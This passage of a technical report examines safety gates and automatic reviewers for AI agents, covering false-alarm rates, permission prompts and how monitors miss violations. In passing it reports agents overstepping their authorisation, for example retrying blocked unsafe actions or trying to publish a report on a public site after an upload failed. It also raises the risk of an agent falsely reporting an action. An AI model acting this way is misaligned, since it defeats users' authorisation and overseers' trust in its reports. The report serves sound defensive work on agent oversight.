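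The program should therefore record such facts directly, and the agent should have no permission to change them. Facts from outside need at least one trusted source, and ideally two. Shivakumar and colleagues' gate discards an address if a later directory lookup returns a different one. This catches a directory that changes during a task, but not one that was wrong from the start. Peng and Wu note that their guarantee fails if an administrator's script changes the same records without going through the gate.

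### Judgements stored as facts

The value of a field such as "contains personal data" usually comes from a classifier, which can be wrong. Once the gate stores "no" like any other database value, later rules use it as if it were certain.

Retries make the problem worse. Suppose a classifier misses personal data in 5% of messages, and the agent rewords a blocked message up to ten times. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one rewording getting through would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Real errors are not independent, but limiting retries is still sensible.

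A fact about where the text came from can often replace the judgement, as in the rule that Alice's text must come from the step that extracts the report's public fields. Someone still has to decide correctly which fields are public. Free text has no list of public fields, so the model should store the classifier's answer with its source and confidence, and a person should review the important cases.

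### Allowing or blocking when the model is unsure

The gates described so far handle uncertainty differently. StateMirror lets a call through if a lookup gives no clear answer, while Agent-C discards a call if its solver runs out of time. Both choices can be reasonable. StateMirror mostly prevents wasted effort, so a missed error does little harm. Discarding the call makes more sense when the action may be impossible to undo, as with a payment or a deletion.

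A strict gate can keep a set *S* of all the states that fit what it knows, and allow an action *a* only if the result would be acceptable in every one:

$$\text{allow}(a) \iff \forall s \in S:\ \text{next}(s,a) \text{ is acceptable}$$

Uncertainty about the state doesn't always require the gate to block an action. If a company has five backups, has to keep at least three, and one deletion has timed out, then four or five backups remain. The gate can allow another deletion, which would leave three or four. It has to block the next one, which could leave two, until a new lookup settles the number. But if the gate has almost no information, *S* contains so many possibilities that the gate blocks nearly everything. Repeating the lookup, waiting or asking a person is then better than guessing.

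The agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether its proposal is safe, because the agent has no information about what changed after it last read the record. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as chance, and 87% of proposals had confidence in the top tenth of the scale.

The message an agent gets after the gate blocks an action also affects whether it tries that action again. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the version had changed and gave them possibly outdated data, the agents retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases. This fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and its current value, but the gate still has to block the remaining attempts.

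*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an earlier check on whether the system is within the conditions for which its safety guarantees were worked out. In the paper's example, a care robot must visit three rooms. One is closed for a medical procedure, so the check removes it from the plan. A corridor is dimly lit but still within the permitted conditions, so the robot may use it at a limited speed. In other situations, the check can reduce the list of permitted tools, require a pause after fewer steps, or hand control to a person.

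This position paper reports no experiments, but its idea also suits software. Before running Terraform, a program could compare the state file with Amazon's list of resources. On Grigorev's new computer, the file was missing but the account already contained resources, so the program would have stopped before creating any duplicates. Such a check covers only the conditions that someone thought to list. It also needs reliable information about the current situation, which can be as hard to get as the facts for the original rule.

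### How detailed the model has to be

Every fact added to the model needs a source and can become outdated, so a more detailed model is not always safer. Peng and Wu limit the model to the facts that the rules may use, which can be a small part of the database.

More exactly, a model has enough detail for a rule if any two situations that look the same in the model get the same decision. If *m*(*s*) is the model's description of the real state *s*, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the correct decision about action *a*, then

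$$m(s)=m(s') \;\Rightarrow\; R(s,a)=R(s',a)$$

The model also has to contain whatever it needs to stay correct after each action.

For the rule about keeping one restorable copy, the model needs a list of the copies and whether each can be restored. A count is not enough, because deleting a corrupted copy leaves the number of restorable copies unchanged, while deleting a good one reduces it. The model does not need each copy's size, owner or last-opened date. If the company later requires copies in two regions, the model will also need each copy's location.

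## What false alarms cost

A gate that blocks whenever it is unsure also stops acceptable actions. Even a low false-alarm rate can make such a gate unusable, because acceptable actions usually far outnumber violations.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and ten of them break a rule. A gate detects 90% of violations and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of acceptable actions. If *b* is the share of actions that are violations, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

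$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d+(1-b)\,f}$$

Here, nine of about 1,009 daily alarms (0.9%) are real, and a false alarm comes every 86 seconds on average. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more than improving detection, since a gate that caught every violation would add only one real alarm a day.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
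| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% |

People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the idea to programs that search computer logs for attacks. In the paper's example, a small site records a million log entries a day, and two intrusions affect ten entries each. Even a detector that flagged all 20 entries would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. When the paper appeared, nobody had tested this in computer security.

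The base rate also makes benchmark results misleading. In the retail tests of NOMOS described earlier, nearly a third of an unguarded agent's changes broke a rule. With violations that common, more than 99% of the example gate's alarms would be real, compared with fewer than 1% at the company with ten violations in a million actions. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic.

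### Interruptions in a long task

Someone who gives an agent a task mostly wants to know whether the work will get done. If each acceptable call has a chance *f* of a false block, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in *n* calls is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If the gate wrongly blocks 0.5% of calls, it interrupts about 63% of 200-call tasks at least once. To interrupt only 5% of them, it could wrongly block no more than about one call in 3,900.

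Real errors tend to cluster, because a faulty rule keeps blocking the same kind of call. The average is still one false block per task, but the blocks fall on fewer tasks and may make those tasks impossible to complete. The faulty baggage gate described earlier, for example, would not affect a customer who only wants to cancel a flight.

### The alarm load of a plant operator

Industrial plants have guidance on how many alarms one person should receive. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users.

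| Situation | Alarms per operator in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Target in steady operation | About 1 |
| Highest long-term load | About 2 |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 |
| The example gate, with one reviewer | 7 |

The target allows ten minutes for an operator to assess the situation, correct it and confirm that the plant is recovering. Some alarms take longer. Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* gives the example of a high-level alarm on a tank with three inlets and three outlets. One or more of the six flows could be wrong, so an operator might handle only a few such alarms an hour.

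Handling the example gate's alarms at ten minutes each would take 168 hours a day, so seven people would have to be on duty around the clock to find nine violations. Reviewing a tool call may take only a minute, but the total would still be almost 17 hours a day. The industrial targets also assume that an alarm requires action, but almost none of this gate's alarms would.

Urbina and colleagues prefer to measure the time between false alarms, which makes an operator's load easy to add up. Their tank detector raised a false alarm about every 170 minutes, so an operator with 17 such tanks would reach the target of one alarm every ten minutes from false alarms alone.

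Alarms can also come too fast for operators to handle even when the daily average is acceptable. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, which is within the target. But 118 of the week's alarms came within 40 minutes and another 134 within 30 minutes, so the operators probably missed many. At Esso's Longford plant in Australia, investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. HPOG's *Alarm handling* warns that operators who face even ten alarms a minute in an emergency will quickly abandon the alarm list.

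Reducing false alarms often starts with fixing a few bad settings. Hollifield reports that 10 to 30 individual alarms commonly produce 60% to 80% of all alarm activations. Developers could likewise rank a gate's rules by how often each one blocks an action and examine the most active ones first.

### False blocks in computer-use tasks

Measured false-alarm rates for agents are often far above these limits. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested four guards based on models from late 2025. One part of the test used 49 actions from ordinary desktop tasks. People had labelled all of them acceptable, so any block was a false alarm.

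| Guard | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 of 49 |
| DeAction, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 2 of 49 |
| GPT 5.1 | 6 of 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a plain prompt | 13 of 49 |

At the last guard's rate, about 95% of ten-action tasks would have at least one false block. Gemini's result is much better, but 49 actions are too few to show that its false-block rate is low. A guard that wrongly blocks 6% of actions would have about a 5% chance of not wrongly blocking any of the 49.

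DeAction had few false blocks partly because it rarely flagged any action as unsafe. Across the whole test, it flagged only 21% of the unsafe actions, compared with 48% for the same model with a plain prompt.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also added hazards to 45 complete tasks. In one, a user wants to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history, and the agent has to keep two other addresses that contain the word "youtube". Without a guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the Gemini guard, it again completed 28 safely, because the guard made one unsafe run safe but halted a run that had succeeded without it. The guard also halted one unsafe run.

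### Permission prompts and automatic approval

Coding agents have traditionally asked users for permission before running a command, and most of these prompts are in effect false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

People who approve almost everything may stop reading the prompts. Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The study comes close to the experiment Axelsson found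 missing, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose.

Many users avoid permission prompts altogether, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which can do almost anything. A check that raises too many false alarms can therefore protect a system less than a weaker check that people leave on.

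Both companies now offer a second model as the reviewer. Anthropic's version, auto mode, allows file reads and edits inside the project without review. A fast filter checks the riskier calls, and if it flags one, the second model reasons about the call before deciding whether to allow it.

| Reviewer | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
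|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. The miss rate for overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised, is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks could be mistakes. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 2% of the reviewer's blocks would be correct. Auto mode is still usable because a false block usually leads to just one retry. The agent receives the reason and looks for another way to continue. It stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode is now the default starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

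Trębacz and colleagues report similar results for OpenAI's reviewer. In a sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the agent's sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of these cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. OpenAI does not report how many of the seven denials were mistakes, but even if all of them were, the false-block rate in this sample would be only 0.07% of all actions.

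These figures come from the companies that sell the agents, and they compare automatic review with how people typically review. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be worse for someone who checks every command carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### The best trade for the information available

Anthropic's second stage reduced false blocks but increased misses. Ray works out the best possible tradeoff between the two when the gate has to rely on a fallible judgement.

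Suppose a gate checks file deletions using only the folder each file is in. The table shows how harmless and forbidden deletions are spread across the folders.

| Folder | Harmless deletions | Forbidden deletions | Forbidden ÷ harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 70% | 10% | 0.14 |
| Shared | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Production | 5% | 60% | 12 |

The best rule first blocks deletions in the folder with the highest ratio. Blocking only production deletions gives 5% false blocks and 40% misses. Also blocking shared deletions raises false blocks to 30% and lowers misses to 10%. The gate can block a random subset of shared deletions to get rates in between.

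The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, implies that no other rule with the same information has fewer false blocks for the same share of misses. Even a vote among ten language models could not beat this rule if the folder were their only information.

If the gate can also look up whether a file has a backup, it can block all production deletions but only those shared-folder deletions where the file has no backup. In the shared folder, 96% of harmless deletions are of files with a backup, compared with 10% of forbidden ones. This rule misses 13% of violations and wrongly blocks 6% of harmless deletions. A gate that checks only the folder would have to wrongly block 27.5% of harmless deletions to get misses down to 13%.

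If harmless and forbidden actions look identical to the gate, it can catch 90% of violations only by blocking 90% of harmless actions too. This is why stopping the calendar leak described earlier from a single run requires so many false alarms. It is also a strong argument for state checks, provided that the fact they add is relevant.

Ray tested how much it helps a judge to know where an instruction came from, using 123 pairs of identical AgentDojo calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output. A judge that doesn't know the source can only guess, so it would pick out the unauthorised call half the time. When given the source, a model with 3 billion parameters was right in 56% of pairs and one with 7 billion in 97%, so the judge needs the ability to use the information as well as the information itself.

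The theorem limits the best possible rule, and many real judges perform well below that limit. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not give permission to overwrite a project's history. A better judge could avoid such errors without any new facts.

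Anthropic later gave the reviewer more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. On synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This fits Ray's argument, but Anthropic does not report false blocks before and after the change, so the reviewer may have become stricter.

Requiring a weak judge to miss very few violations can make it useless. Ray gave 23 judges 132 short instructions from AgentDojo and used a standard statistical method to set each judge's threshold. When misses had to stay below 5%, every judge blocked everything. With a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but wrongly blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. The judges had almost no context, and only 35 of the instructions were violations, so the method had to set very cautious thresholds.

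### How a block changes what the agent does next

The theorem covers a single decision. Over a whole task, blocking an action can change what the agent proposes next, so recordings of runs without a gate are a poor guide to how well a gate will work.

Ray proves this with two imaginary systems that behave identically without a gate and get the same scores from the judge. After a first block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Recordings made without a gate contain no blocks, so the two systems look the same in them.

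Anthropic describes a real case in which an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped the second attempt. The upload didn't fail because of a false block, but a false block could have led the agent to do the same thing.

Ray also reran an agent on AgentDojo tasks with a gate in place, using 949 runs for each setting.

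| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped nearly all the attacks, but mainly by blocking most of the agent's actions. The larger judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge and 5 succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the counts were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but replaying old recordings through the gate could not have revealed any attack that succeeded only with a gate.

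A gate with memory can benefit from the same feedback. Ray calculated the best policies for a small model in which a blocked agent may try once more and the chance of an unsafe run is limited to 5%. The penalty for intervening was 0.55 for a gate that stored everything so far and 1.14 for a gate that applied the same rule at every step.

### What each response costs when the alarm is false

Whether a gate should act on a doubtful alarm depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that an action is a violation, *w* the cost of a false block and *λ* the cost of a miss. If blocking has no effect on later actions, the gate should block when

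$$p > \frac{w}{w+\lambda}$$

If a miss costs $10,000 and a false block costs $1 for a retry, the gate should block any action with more than a 0.01% chance of being a violation. If a false block instead ruins $500 worth of overnight work, the threshold rises to 4.8%. In the example at the start of this section, only 0.9% of the gate's alarms were real, so blocking on them would be worthwhile in the first case but not the second. Ray's more general rule also accounts for what the agent is likely to do after a block.

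The choice of response largely determines *w*.

| Response | What a false alarm costs | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Block and give the reason | Usually one retry | No other route exists, or the other route is riskier |
| Ask a person | A wait, and less attention to later requests | Alarms are frequent, or nobody is available |
| Substitute a safer action | A result that differs from the request | The agent or user does not learn of the change |
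| Allow, inspect and undo | The work done since the last snapshot | The action affects something outside the snapshot |

Each unnecessary request for human review makes the next review less reliable, so human review works best for the few alarms that remain after checks that take less effort. When a person does review an action, a clear description of its effect is more useful than the bare command, as the study by Hossain and colleagues suggested.

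Instead of blocking an action, the gate can substitute a safer one so that the agent can continue the task. It might move a file to a recycling bin instead of deleting it, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. If the alarm was false, the user can empty the bin or send the draft. But the gate has to tell the agent about the substitution, or the agent may report that it sent the email. According to Ray, substitution can be less disruptive than blocking if the replacement is always safe.

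Allowing an action and undoing it later can be the least disruptive response inside a sandbox. If Caper, described earlier, restores a snapshot by mistake, the user loses the result of one command.

Operators can also wait before deciding whether to act on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies for users who trigger alerts, because most of these users are not attackers. Waiting is reasonable if the possible harm builds up slowly, but not if a single action could delete the only copy of a database.

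### When the response causes the harm

Wrongly blocking an action is sometimes more dangerous than allowing it. Suppose the password for a company's payment service has leaked. An agent creates a new password, switches the company's software to it and then tries to delete the old one. A rule against deleting passwords blocks the last step, so anyone who has the leaked password can still use it. Someone reading the transcript may think the problem is nearly solved.

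Wrongly blocking an action can also leave a system half changed. An agent moving a website to a new server might shut down the old server before starting the new one. If the check wrongly blocks the second step, the website stays offline. Blocking the first step would have delayed the move but kept the website running.

The gate should therefore check all the steps of such a change before the first one takes effect. If that is impossible, it needs a safe way to return to the starting point that its rules permit. For each step, the developer also has to decide whether doing nothing is safe, which it was not for McLaughlin's cooling pump.

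When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it has no person to ask, and repeated blocks end the process. This stops an agent that keeps attempting something forbidden, but a series of false blocks could also leave a job unfinished at a bad moment.

### When a gate raises task success

A gate can also improve an agent's work by rescuing more runs than it ruins. In OSGuard, the Gemini guard rescued one run and ruined one, so the number of safe completions did not change.

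The airline gates of Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, raised a small model's success rate considerably. The agent often attempted changes that the airline's policy did not allow, and a single wrong change to the database failed the task. A correct rejection gave the agent another chance to succeed. Violations were also common enough that the base rate was not a serious problem.

A gate that raises an agent's success rate may lower it after the developer switches to a better model. If the new agent rarely attempts a forbidden change, the gate prevents few failed runs, while a faulty rule may block legitimate actions as often as before. The gate might still be worth keeping if the violations it prevents are serious enough. Developers need to repeat the comparison with and without the gate whenever they change the model.
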